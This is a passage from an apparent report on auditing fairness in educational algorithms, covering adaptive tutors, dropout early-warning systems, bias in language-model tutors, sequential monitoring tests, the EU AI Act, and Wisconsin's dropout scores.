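Researchers disagree about how much weight to give learning time. Doroudi and Brunskill call an outcome equitable if groups reach the same level of knowledge, even if one takes longer. They concede that a tutor could achieve this by giving everyone an enormous amount of practice, so they treat wasted time as a secondary concern. Tschiatschek and colleagues include time in their definition, calling a tutor equitable if it teaches every student all the skills in the fewest exercises possible for that student. No real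 tutor can do this, because it would have to know from the start how each student learns.

Both definitions allow very unequal workloads. The tutor that taught both groups 97% of the skills gave slower students 493 exercises and faster students 120. A school with time for only 200 exercises per student would have to choose between teaching slower students fewer skills well and teaching them all the skills badly. Less practice per skill can be better. Stinar and colleagues cite a study in which students learned more overall when the tutor lowered its mastery threshold, because they reached more topics.

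The most useful measure is often the benefit of one policy over another, since the school has to choose between the policies on offer. The cleanest way to measure this benefit is to assign students to policies at random, as Chung and colleagues did in Taipei. A school that can't run a trial has to rely on old records.

### Judging a policy from past data

The usual method gives more weight to past students whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. If a student went through $k$ decisions, the weight is

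$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{k} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action the old tutor took in state $s_t$, and each $\pi$ is the probability that a policy takes that action. The auditor then calculates the weighted average result for each group.

These weights become extreme within a few decisions, and a real tutor makes hundreds about each student. Suppose the old tutor picked one of four difficulty levels at random each time, and the new policy always picks one particular level in each state. After three decisions, only one student in 64 will have followed the new policy's path by chance. Out of 1,000 students, that leaves about 16, each of whom counts as 64 people. After five decisions, about one student is left. In a group of 42 disabled students, the expected number is below one after three decisions, so the records could contain no disabled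 student who followed the new policy's path.

The method also fails if the old policy never took the action being evaluated. The simplified tutor always stopped at 14 exercises, so no weighting of its records can estimate the effect of 20. The method also requires the old tutor's probabilities, which the auditor may not be able to reconstruct later. A school that wants to compare policies should therefore ask the vendor to log each action and its probability, and to add a little randomness to close decisions.

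Alternatively, the auditor can build a model of how students respond and run the new policy on it. This gives an answer for any policy and any group, however small, but the answer depends on the model's assumptions.

### Simulating rules for contacting students

*An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, April 2026) applies this approach to dropout, using 32,593 enrolments at Britain's Open University. The records show when students withdrew but not whom staff had contacted, so they can't be used to measure how well contact works.

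The framework first estimates each student's risk of withdrawing in each week, $h_t$. Multiplying the chances of staying gives the student's survival, the probability of still being enrolled in week $T$:

$$S(T) = \prod_{t \le T} (1-h_t)$$

A rule then sets who gets help and when. In the main example, help starts the first time a student goes a week without using the online learning platform, and lasts two weeks. If contact cuts the risk of withdrawing by 8% during that time, as the researchers assume, survival to week 18 rises by 1.1 percentage points, or about 106 of the 9,778 enrolments in the test data. If contact cut the risk by 60%, survival would rise by 8.7 points. The researchers stress that assuming contact lowers the risk guarantees an improvement, and that none of these figures estimates a real effect.

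The framework also measures the survival gap between groups. Under the simulated rule, survival rose by 0.05 percentage points less for women than for men, and by 0.04 points less for disabled students than for other students. Both differences were statistically significant, but da Silva and colleagues rightly call them negligible.

The simulated results are also poor evidence that the rule would be fair. The simulation assumes that everyone responds to contact in the same way, so the gap can change only because groups differ in their risks and in how often they trigger the rule. If a standard email helped disabled students half as much as others, the simulation would not show it. The weekly predictions were also less well calibrated for disabled students, with an average error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for others.

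The framework usefully makes the rule explicit, so anyone can see which students the rule selects, change the waiting time and run it again without retraining the model. Da Silva and colleagues point out that a week of inactivity may reflect a job, caring duties or poor internet access rather than lost interest. A college could use the framework to see which groups it would contact most often under a given rule, then run a trial to find out whether contact helps them.

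### Measuring bias that builds up

Other measures track repeated decisions directly. causalfragility-lab's *Longitudinal Bias Auditing for Sequential Decision Systems* (2026), the manual for a free software package, defines several for yes-or-no decisions. The package adds up the gaps between groups in each period to get a *cumulative burden*. The *retention gap* is the difference between groups in how often a favourable decision is followed by another. The *recovery gap* is the difference in how often an unfavourable decision is followed by a favourable one.

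The manual illustrates these with invented loan applications, but they also apply to a tutor that sets harder or easier work each week. Suppose 75% of each group starts on harder work.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On harder work, and stay there the next week | 90% | 85% | 5 points (retention) |
| On easier work, and move up the next week | 30% | 20% | 10 points (recovery) |
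| On harder work after one week | 75% | 69% | 6 points |
| On harder work after five weeks | 75% | 59% | 16 points |
| On harder work after ten weeks | 75% | 57% | 18 points |

Over ten weeks, the cumulative burden is about 1.5, so the average student in group B got about one and a half fewer weeks of harder work. An auditor who looked only at the first week would have seen a 6-point gap and might have dismissed it.

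The package also has an *amplification index*, which compares the gap among people whose last decision was favourable (the retention gap) with the gap among those whose last decision was unfavourable (the recovery gap). If the two differ, earlier decisions are affecting the current disparity. The manual allows two opposite sign conventions for the index, so an audit report should show both gaps next to it.

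These measures require knowing which decision is favourable. This is obvious for a loan, but in teaching, harder work benefits only a student who is ready for it. The measures also miss any harm from treating different students identically. For example, the simplified tutor would have a cumulative burden of zero, despite the 22-point gap in what students learned.

The package can adjust for ability, but if the tutor's earlier choices lowered a student's scores, adjusting for those scores hides part of the unfairness the audit is meant to find. It is safer to adjust only for what the school knew before the tutor's first decision, and to publish the unadjusted figures too.

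### What simulated students can show

Simulated students let an auditor test a tutor over a whole sequence of decisions. The results are evidence about learning only if the simulated students closely resemble real ones.

So far, simulated students resemble real ones only weakly. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) used about 1,900 real conversations between middle school students and human tutors on Eedi. They gave language models the conversation up to a certain point and compared each model's next reply with what the student had actually written. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1 with simple instructions made the same error 2% of the time, and the best model trained on real conversations did so 8% of the time. Trained models matched the kind of reply, such as a question or an attempted answer, about two-thirds of the time, compared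 with half for GPT-4.1.

Matching a real student's exact error is a demanding test for a simulated student, since two real students might also make different errors. But a tutor's main job is to respond to mistakes, and an audit based on the wrong mistakes may miss the ones that differ between groups. Asking a model to play "an immigrant student" may also produce a stereotype, and the auditor would then be measuring the tutor's response to that stereotype.

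Simulated learning gains need similar caution. Kadir (2026), in *From Untamed Black Box to Interpretable Pedagogical Orchestration*, built a tutor in which fixed rules choose each teaching action and a language model only puts it into words. The system logs which rule applied at every turn. In 2,400 simulated runs, it always required an attempt before giving a hint, while an ordinary language-model tutor did so 62% of the time. Yet the ordinary tutor produced a larger gain in estimated mastery (0.70, compared with 0.40 for the rule-based tutor) and gave more hints per conversation (6.8, compared with 0.44).

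Kadir argues that the extra hints inflated the gain. This is plausible, because students who get the answer from the tutor haven't shown that they know it. Only a later test of real students without hints could settle this. The logs are useful either way, because an auditor can use them to check which rule led to each decision. But they don't make the rules fair. A limit on hints for everyone could hold back the students who need the most help, much as the limit of 14 exercises did.

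### Tutors trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Developers use it to make language models teach better, for instance by rewarding hints that don't give away the answer. The five models Zhao and colleagues tested included one tutor trained this way, TutorRL-7B, and the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-7B. Comparing the two gives some idea of how the training affected different groups.

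Both tutors discussed 907 mathematics questions and 500 each in physics and chemistry with the simulated student, for up to ten turns per conversation. Another language model scored their replies. The table gives gaps on the study's scale, where a gap of 0.10 or more counts as meaningful.

| Gap | Subject | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between native and non-native English speakers, all teaching measures | Mathematics | 0.069 | 0.144 |
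| | Chemistry | 0.114 | 0.177 |
| | Physics | 0.081 | 0.137 |
| In the tone of corrections, all groups | Chemistry | 0.159 | 0.104 |
| | Physics | 0.294 | 0.163 |
| In recognising mistakes, all groups | Mathematics | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| | Physics | 0.150 | 0.212 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the training redistributed bias without removing it. The figures support that conclusion for this pair of models, but one pair isn't enough to establish what reinforcement learning does in general. The gaps are also averages of absolute values, so they don't indicate which group was taught better, and random variation inflates them.

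The change may have occurred because developers usually reward average teaching quality, so a tutor can score well by improving most conversations even if it does less for a smaller group. TutorRL's developers also trained it with students simulated by prompting a language model, the approach that did poorly in the tests by Scarlatos and colleagues. Reporting the reward separately for each group during training would at least show when the groups start to diverge.

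### Identical cases with different students

The school-counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues is one of the largest audits that change only the student's apparent group. The researchers collected 40,500 responses from each of six models, 243,000 in all, and corrected their results for the large number of comparisons.

Half of the essays in *Marked Pedagogies* were about community service and half about a supposed alien face on Mars. According to The Hechinger Report, the researchers submitted each essay once without a description of the writer and 12 more times with different descriptions. They then looked for words that appeared unusually often in the feedback for each group. FutureEd reports that the extra praise for essays attributed to Black students sometimes emphasised leadership or power.

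The results for race and gender were less stable than those for achievement or learning needs. When the researchers analysed the two essay topics separately, the most distinctive words for a trait such as low achievement or lack of motivation overlapped by 63–72%. The overlap for race and gender was only 24–38%, although some of the differing words were near-synonyms. An auditor who tested only one essay topic could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how a tool treats Black or female students. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than explicit descriptions.

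In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues tested which material nine models selected or wrote for students. This is closer to planning than feedback is, because the material affects what a student can learn next. They found significant differences by race, sex, disability, income and national origin. They reported both an average bias score and the largest difference between groups, which is sensible because one badly served group can be missed in an average.

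Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when the tutor has the wrong gender for a student. They assigned the simulated student a gender and gave the tutor either the same gender or the other one. In 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject, the gender gap was larger when the genders didn't match. For GPT-5-mini in physics, it rose from 0.165 to 0.290. An error in a school's records could therefore change how a tutor teaches, and the student would have no way of knowing.

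A behaviour plan sets out what staff should do as a situation develops, so writing one is a planning task. The test that Chalkbeat reported used prompts split evenly between male and female names and by race. Gemini's plan for Annie recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. Lakeesha's plan called for "immediate" responses and reinforcement only of "desired behaviors", and Kareem's didn't mention reinforcement.

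These differences are small in a single document, but staff act on a plan for months. If a stricter plan leads them to record more incidents, those incidents may go into the prompt for the next plan and could make it stricter still. Common Sense Media warns that such tools work from limited information, while a good plan draws on several sources over a long period. An auditor could test for a build-up by giving the tool the same invented child over several rounds, adding identical incidents to each file, and comparing the final plans. The auditor could also let the incidents vary with the previous plan, but the result would then depend on the auditor's guess about how children and staff respond.

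## Auditing a system that keeps changing

An audit describes the version of a system that the auditor tested. By the time a school reads the report, the provider may have retrained or replaced the model, and the student population may have changed too. A yearly audit detects such changes late. To find them sooner, an auditor needs to know which kinds of change appear in the system's output and which appear only in what later happens to students.

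### Five sources of change

The most familiar source of change is new kinds of students. This is one form of distribution shift, a change over time in the students, in the data about them, or in the link between that data and their outcomes. It isn't always harmful. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested dropout models across four American public universities with different student populations. At each university, they combined the predictions of models from the other three by voting, and the results were about as accurate and as fair as those of a model trained locally. In an earlier study that they cite, a model built at one liberal arts college missed 15% of at-risk students there, but between 16% and 39% at four partner colleges. A college whose intake changes has good reason to check its model, but shouldn't assume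 that the model has failed.

Retraining changes the model, usually on a schedule the provider sets, but a policy that learns while in use changes without a release date. Most adaptive tutors update their estimate of each student after every answer but do not change the policy that picks exercises. A tutor whose policy learns also uses one month's results to change how it picks exercises for everyone the next month. Two students with identical records could then get different exercises because one started later.

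A supplier can also replace the language model inside a tutor or planning tool without changing what the teacher sees on screen. Zhao and colleagues compared a tutor before and after extra training meant to improve its teaching, and found that the gap between native and non-native English speakers was larger afterwards in all three subjects.

The last source is support that works. If advisors help a flagged student and she finishes, the college records a false alarm.

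To tell these changes apart, an auditor can keep frozen test cases, meaning a fixed set of student records or prompts to run through every version of the system. The table shows the effect each source of change would typically have.

| Source of change | Answers on frozen cases | Flag rates or answers for current students | Error rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New kinds of students | Stay the same | Usually change | May change |
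| Retraining | Change | Usually change | May change |
| A policy that learns while in use | Drift | Drift | No right answer to compare with |
| A new language model | Change, often abruptly | Change, often abruptly | Often no right answer to compare with |
| Support that works | Stay the same | Stay the same until the college retrains the model | Change |

An auditor who sees only the outputs can therefore detect a new model or a policy that updates itself as it learns, and often a new student body. The auditor can't tell from outputs that support is working, and will miss a change in what the records mean, such as a year of more generous high school grading, unless the flag rates also change.

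If the auditor runs frozen cases through a live tutor whose policy learns, the tutor may learn from the test, so the provider should supply a separate copy. With a language model, the auditor also has to run each case enough times to learn how much the output normally varies.

### When support changes the outcome

Successful support can have a large effect. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, 300 would leave without help, and the early warning system flags 210 of them. If advising persuades a third of those 210 to stay, the number who leave falls from 300 to 230.

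| | Nobody gets help | Advising works for a third |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not finish | 300 | 230 |
| Missed | 90 of 300 (30%) | 90 of 230 (39%) |
| False alarms | 70 of 700 (10%) | 140 of 770 (18%) |
| Flags that look right | 210 of 280 (75%) | 140 of 280 (50%) |

The predictions are identical in both columns, but the system looks much worse in the second because the college used it well. Effective advising can also produce a false gap between groups. If advising worked for men and had no effect on women, an auditor would find that the system missed 39% of the men and 30% of the women who left, and might conclude that it served men worse.

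Retraining on these outcomes builds the problem into the new model, which learns that students like the 70 who stayed usually finish. It stops flagging them, and they stop getting help. A college can at least record who received support, so that an auditor can examine those students separately. A lottery provides better evidence. If advisors can reach only half of the students near the cut-off anyway, the college can choose that half at random and use the others to check the predictions.

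Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an outcome feedback loop in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They count it as a loop only if someone reuses the altered outcome, for instance to retrain or check the model. The table applies their five types of feedback loop to education.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Who applies | A group with low admission rates stops applying |
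| Individual | The student | Applicants study harder to meet a published admission rule |
| Feature | The student's record | Applicants train for an entrance test without becoming better prepared |
| Outcome | The result the college records | A flagged student gets help and finishes |
| Model | The data for retraining | The college learns outcomes only for applicants it admitted |

Sampling loops are easy to overlook because the students who stopped applying aren't in the data. In a simulated content platform with 1,000 users, Pagan and colleagues found that one group shrank from 504 users to 89 as people who got no recommendations quit the platform. An auditor who looked only at the remaining users would have seen little sign of this decline.

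Feedback loops can also reduce bias. In another simulation, the platform began by underestimating one group's interests, then corrected the error as it collected accurate data. An auditor who finds a loop still has to measure whether it increases or reduces bias.

### Waiting for outcomes

A tutoring system gets the result of a student's next exercise within minutes, but a college waits years to learn who completed a programme. If the college retrains its early warning system every year and its programmes last three years, it will have replaced the model about three times before it has full results for the first version.

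The college knows that a student has dropped out as soon as they leave, but it can't confirm that anyone has finished until the programme ends. In the first year, it can therefore calculate the share of early leavers whom the system missed, but it can't yet measure false alarms. Early leavers may also differ from students who leave later, so this first figure can be misleading.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

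An auditor who wants early warning might run a standard significance test every week. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of flagging a perfectly fair system. Over a 30-week school year, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{30}$, or 79%, if the tests are independent. When each week's test reuses data from earlier weeks, the tests are not independent and the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

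One correction is to make each test stricter. An auditor who knows there will be 30 tests can divide the 5% significance level by 30. An auditor who doesn't know when monitoring will end can halve the level each time, but by the tenth test it is about 0.005%, and the test would detect only a very large gap.

### Auditing by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this with a test that the auditor can check after every student. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets that the system treats two groups differently. For each pair of students, one from each group, the auditor sets a stake before seeing the system's decisions. The auditor's wealth $K$ then changes according to

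$$K_t = K_{t-1} \times \left(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t^0 - Y_t^1)\right)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is the stake and each $Y$ is 1 if the system flags that student and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 0.25 on men being flagged more often, wealth grows by 25% when the system flags only the man and falls by 25% when it flags only the woman. It stays the same when the system treats both alike. The auditor rejects the claim that the flag rates are equal as soon as wealth reaches 20.

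If the flag rates are equal, a win is as likely as an equal loss, so an auditor's wealth stays at 1 on average. Suppose 1,000 auditors each start with one unit, bet on fair systems, and stop if they reach 20. Fair bets can't raise their average wealth, so together they should still hold about 1,000 units, and no more than about 50 of them can hold 20. The false alarm rate is therefore at most 5%, no matter when or how often they look, because no stopping rule can make fair bets profitable on average. The general result is called Ville's inequality.

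In the earlier example, the system flags 28% of men and 19% of women. In a random pair, the chance that only the man is flagged is $0.28 \times 0.81$, or 22.7%, and the chance that only the woman is flagged is $0.19 \times 0.72$, or 13.7%. The best fixed stake is the difference between these chances divided by their sum, or about 0.25. With this stake, wealth roughly triples every 100 pairs, and the auditor needs about 270 pairs on average to reach 20.

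In practice, an auditor doesn't know the best stake in advance. Chugg and colleagues start the stake at zero and adjust it after each pair based on earlier results. This lets the auditor bet in either direction but takes longer than using the best fixed stake. The number of pairs needed also rises steeply as the gap shrinks. With flag rates of 28% and 23.5%, half the original gap, an auditor using even the best fixed stake needs about 1,130 pairs.

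A college that enrols 500 women and 500 men a year could often detect the 9-point gap within one intake. A college with 50 women a year would need more than five years, and would probably have a different system by then. When one group is much larger, the auditor can bet on the average of its recent members, but the smaller group still limits the number of bets.

Chugg and colleagues compared betting with a shuffling test that they repeated on successive batches of data. The shuffling test raised far too many false alarms when uncorrected, and was slower than betting when corrected with the halving rule. They then ran a fair model for 400 steps before switching to an unfair one. Betting still detected the gap without exceeding its allowed false alarm rate. The corrected shuffling test sometimes exceeded that rate, because shuffling is valid only if old and new data are interchangeable.

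The method is guaranteed to detect a gap only if the gap persists, so it may miss one that lasts a single term. It also tests whether the gap is exactly zero, which is true of almost no real system. An auditor willing to tolerate a 5-point gap could subtract 0.05 from the difference before each bet, but would then need over 1,300 pairs to detect the 9-point gap.

A detected gap in flag rates doesn't prove unfairness either, since the system in this example had equal error rates for men and women. The auditor can bet on error rates instead, using only students who didn't finish, but then has to wait for the outcomes.

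### Updates that leave a finding intact

A provider could avoid a new audit by showing that an update preserves whatever the last audit measured. One earlier approach required the updated model to give the same answers on the audited cases. Ajarra and Basu (2026) argue in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this is too strict, because a model that must keep those answers can barely change.

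Their theory, published in January, requires only that the update keep the same value of the audited property. For statistical parity, if the old model flags 28% of men and 19% of women, the new one can flag entirely different people as long as the gap remains 9 points. The provider tells the auditor what class of models it might switch to, such as decision trees of a certain size. The auditor then uses the old model's outputs on a sample to find one model in that class with the same gap (a weak audit) or all of them (a strong audit).

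The cost in samples grows with the precision the auditor wants and with the variety of models allowed. For a weak audit of $N$ possible models, with error at most $\varepsilon$ and a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, a sufficient number is of the order of

$$\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{8N}{\delta}$$

For 1,000 possible models, a 5-point error and 95% confidence, this comes to about 86,000 students. Halving the error to 2.5 points would quadruple the number.

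Most useful classes contain infinitely many models, so Ajarra and Basu measure a class's variety by how many different patterns of treatment it can produce, a measure they call the SP dimension. For example, models that separate students with a straight line can label three students in eight ways, but only five of these count as different when two of the students belong to one group and one to the other. If the dimension is infinite, no sample is large enough. The sufficient sample size also grows when the groups are uneven. It is about five times as large when one group makes up 5% of the sample as when the split is even.

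These are worst-case guarantees, and the method did much better in practice. Ajarra and Basu tested it on COMPAS and on a public dataset of student performance, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 samples, the error in statistical parity was 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on the student data.

A college that already has the new version can simply run it on stored records and count the flags. At the flag rates above, about 550 students from each group would be enough to estimate the gap to within 5 points, without waiting for outcomes. The theory is more useful for agreeing in advance on what a provider may change.

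Preserving statistical parity is also a weak safeguard. A new model could keep the gap at 9 points by flagging 28% of men and 19% of women at random, and it would be useless to advisors. The gap that an update preserves may also be unfair. Ajarra and Basu extend the framework to prediction error, but a college would want error rates for each group, which require data on student outcomes. They leave continuous monitoring of language models to future work.

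### Runtime monitors and correcting algorithms

A runtime monitor is a program that runs beside a system, reads each decision and outcome as it arrives, and raises an alarm when a gap between groups passes a set limit. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues replayed the COMPAS records from Florida in date order to simulate live monitoring. COMPAS predicts reoffending within two years, so the monitor could not assess its fairness for the first two years. Less than a month after the first full outcomes arrived, the monitor showed that the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differed by more than the 10-point limit.

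An early warning system would have a similar silent period, lasting until its students finish their studies. A monitor could hardly shorten that wait, but it would check the results as they arrive, often months before the next scheduled audit.

To prevent alarms based on the first few people, Baumeister and colleagues start each group in their monitor with imaginary past cases. In the COMPAS test, each group began with 100 cases, half of them positive. This works less well when the groups differ in size. Suppose a system misses 4 of 13 disabled students who leave and 90 of 300 other students who leave, about 30% in both groups. With the imaginary cases added, the monitor would calculate 48% and 35% and raise a false alarm. A college could avoid this by counting 30% of the imaginary cases as misses instead of 50%.

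They also simulated a university that assigns seminar places, running 2,000 scenarios for each way of choosing students. With 80 imaginary cases and a limit of 10 points, assigning places at random set off 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalize acceptance rates. With 30 imaginary cases, the ratio fell to about 6. A school that buys a monitor should run this kind of simulation with its own numbers before relying on the alarms.

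Other monitors differ mainly in what they assume about change. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) assumes that the system has settled into a stable pattern, and argues that any system that has run for a long time has done so. That is doubtful in a college, where a new intake arrives every year. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) needs no model of how the system makes decisions. It also offers a stronger guarantee for when the estimates should all hold at the same time, which addresses the problem of weekly tests. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) covers bias that changes over time. In one of its settings, the monitor has to know which of several known states the system is in, and a vendor might not reveal that.

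Basu and Das (2025), in *The Fair Game*, connect the auditor to an algorithm that corrects the system. As the data and the law change, the auditor keeps estimating the bias and the algorithm keeps adjusting the predictions. Reinforcement learning would train the pair to keep the average bias low over time. Basu and Das also want to define how much companies may update a model between audits. They point out that New York City's law on hiring software requires a yearly audit but offers no guidance on updates in between.

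The proposal is still mostly a research plan. Basu and Das write that existing auditors can accurately audit only systems that stay the same, and they list six open problems, including whether the auditor and the corrector would ever reach a stable state. The betting test doesn't contradict them, because it detects that a gap exists without giving a running estimate of its size. Letting an algorithm optimize the auditor's measure is also risky. In *Fairness Theatre*, one correction brought true positive rates closer together by removing struggling students from the advisors' list, and an automatic corrector could do the same every week unless someone checked its effects on students.

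None of these papers tests its method on a live school system. The betting method was tested on credit and census data, the theory of updates on a stored student dataset, and the COMPAS monitor on simulated seminar places. *The Fair Game* presents no experiment. Gardner and colleagues used real records from four universities, but they studied moving a model between institutions rather than monitoring one over time.

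### What the EU's AI Act says about change

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. This requirement clearly covers a model that retrains on its own decisions. It fits outcome loops less well, because in those loops the output is useful and the advisor's help distorts the data.

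A provider must repeat its assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". The text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Recital 128* adds that changes from continued learning don't count if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start.

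This rule gives providers a good reason to plan updates, but a vague plan could cover almost anything. For example, a provider might write that it will retrain every year on new student records, which describes the procedure but doesn't limit the result. A better plan would also state how far each group's error rates may move before the provider has to stop. Replacing a language model isn't automatic learning, so it falls under the general definition. Whether it counts would depend on what the provider had planned and whether the new model affects compliance.

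Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale and correct problems. One reason for this duty, according to a recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, is that some systems keep learning. Providers must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discrimination by a system could qualify. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the July 2026 amendment dropped a planned binding template for monitoring plans. The Commission must instead issue guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start for education.

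The school, however, holds most of the information that would show whether an early warning system works. A provider can monitor flag rates from its own servers, but it learns who graduated only if the school tells it. Most early warning systems probably fall outside the high-risk list, in which case none of these duties apply.

The exemption for older systems also covers later sales of the same model. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before 2 December 2027, the provider can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays the same. A private college could therefore buy an exempt system years after the deadline.

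The exemption also gives providers a reason to leave a known problem unfixed. If an audit found that an old model missed older students, redesigning it could make the provider subject to all the duties. A recital treats a significant design change as essentially the same as a substantial modification, but the definition of a substantial modification refers to the provider's first assessment, which an older system never had. It is also unclear whether routine retraining counts as such a change. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating that a documented fairness correction doesn't end the exemption.

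### A workable regime

A college can do much of the work of auditing a changing system by keeping simple records. It should store the system's version with every prediction, along with the date, the cut-off and, for a language model, the supplier's exact model name and the standing instructions. When outcomes arrive three years later, an auditor can match them to the version that made the prediction. Without these records, the auditor would have to average results across several models and couldn't tell which one had caused a gap.

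Before each update, the college or the provider runs the frozen cases through the old and new versions. For an early warning system, these can be records of past students whose outcomes are known, so the new version's error rates can be calculated immediately. The college should add recent students each year and keep the original set for comparison, because a model can do well on old records and badly on current students. For a language-model tool, the cases can be invented prompts that differ only in the student's apparent group. Some cases should stay secret so that the provider can't prepare for them.

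The college should choose its triggers in advance. Besides a new version, a new cut-off or a large change in who enrols, these could include a betting score of 20 or a shift of more than a few points in a group's flag rate. Each trigger needs a named person who must respond within a set time.

If a new version fails, the college returns to the previous one. This works only if the old version still runs, so the contract should require notice of changes and a period when both versions are available. These terms matter most for tools built on language models, because the tool's maker may depend on another company that retires old models. Returning to an old version doesn't help when the students, rather than the model, have changed. Advisors should then review the affected group themselves until the provider has a better model.

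The main burden is staff time. A district that tests four language-model tools with 50 prompts for each of six groups has 1,200 answers to score after every update. A second language model can score them cheaply, but the district must also freeze that model, or it can't tell whether a change in scores came from the tool or the scorer.

Watching more groups also makes detection slower. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5% across ten comparisons, an auditor would raise the betting threshold for each from 20 to 200. The 9-point gap would then take about 470 pairs to detect instead of 270.

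Cuatrecasas notes that under the amended AI Act, an organisation that uses sensitive data such as ethnicity to correct a bias must delete the data afterwards. A college in the EU may therefore be unable to keep a permanent test set with ethnic labels, and would have to rely on sex and age or on invented cases.

Testing also delays improvements. If a new version would identify many more struggling students, a month of checks can delay help for those students. The college could run both versions during that month and let advisors contact anyone either version flags, if they have time. A college without the resources for the full regime should start by recording which version made each prediction, since this takes little effort and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

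## What audits and disclosure have changed for students

An audit helps students only if an institution acts on it. The institution can correct the system to make fewer harmful errors. It can withdraw the system, which ends the errors along with any help the system brought. Or it can change only the paperwork, for instance by publishing a notice, and keep making the same decisions. Three systems that made decisions about students and one group of tools that ranks job applicants have public records long enough to compare.

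| System | What examiners found | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin's dropout scores, 2012–2023 | More false alarms for Black and Hispanic students; no clear effect on graduation | Withdrawn |
| England's exam grades, 2020 | No wider gaps between groups, but many students with lower grades than their teachers proposed | Withdrawn; most students got better grades |
| Dutch checks on student grants, 2012–2023 | More checks on students with a non-European migration background | Withdrawn; apology and compensation |
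| New York City's hiring software, audited since 2023 | Few published audits | Mostly paperwork |

No institution in the table is known to have corrected its system and kept using it. Some corrections may not be public, since a college that changes a cut-off has little reason to announce it. But withdrawing a system is also easier than correcting it, because a correction requires data, staff and agreement about what counts as fair.

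### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's early warning system used more than 40 facts about each middle school student, including race, family income and test scores. It gave each student a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating from high school on time. The state set the cutoff at 78.5 and put a margin of error of about 3 points around each score. Schools saw red (high risk) beside a student's name if the whole range was below the cutoff, yellow if the range included the cutoff, and green otherwise. About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow.

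In 2021, Wisconsin's education department analyzed the fairness of its dropout algorithm and found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The department didn't tell the schools. The figures came out in April 2023 through a press investigation, which The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) summarizes.

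*We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), written by two high school students for The Markup, repeats another figure, that the system's predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. That figure can only refer to the warnings. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) followed about 215,000 eighth graders and found that roughly 70% of red students graduated on time, compared with 83% of yellow and 97% of green students. A red label was usually wrong if a teacher took it to mean "will not graduate". But red students were also about ten times as likely as green ones to miss on-time graduation, so the colours did sort students by risk.

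Perdomo and colleagues' conclusion about race appears to be the opposite of the state's. The scores were too pessimistic for everyone, especially white students. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups were at equal risk.

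The two findings are compatible if the state measured false alarms as a share of students who went on to graduate, because that share tends to be higher for groups that graduate less often, such as Black students in Wisconsin. But correcting them would require different changes. Reducing false alarms for Black students would mean taking some of them off the list, while making the scores accurate would raise white students' scores the most.

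Disclosure didn't help in Wisconsin because the explanation of the scores was wrong. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 means that 60% of similar students had graduated on time. In the eighth-grade data, about 80% of non-white students with that score actually graduated on time, and the rate was even higher for white students.

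### Did a red label help?

Comparing red students with green ones can't show whether the label helped, because the red students were already in more trouble. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares students just either side of the threshold. With a margin of 3 points, a student who scored 75.4 was red and one who scored 75.6 was yellow. Such students are nearly identical except for the label, so any jump in graduation rates at the threshold is probably due to what schools did for red students.

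Very few students are exactly at the threshold, so the researchers included everyone within one point of it. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side and measured the gap between the two lines at the threshold.

| Change of label | Students compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow to red | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
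| Green to yellow | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |

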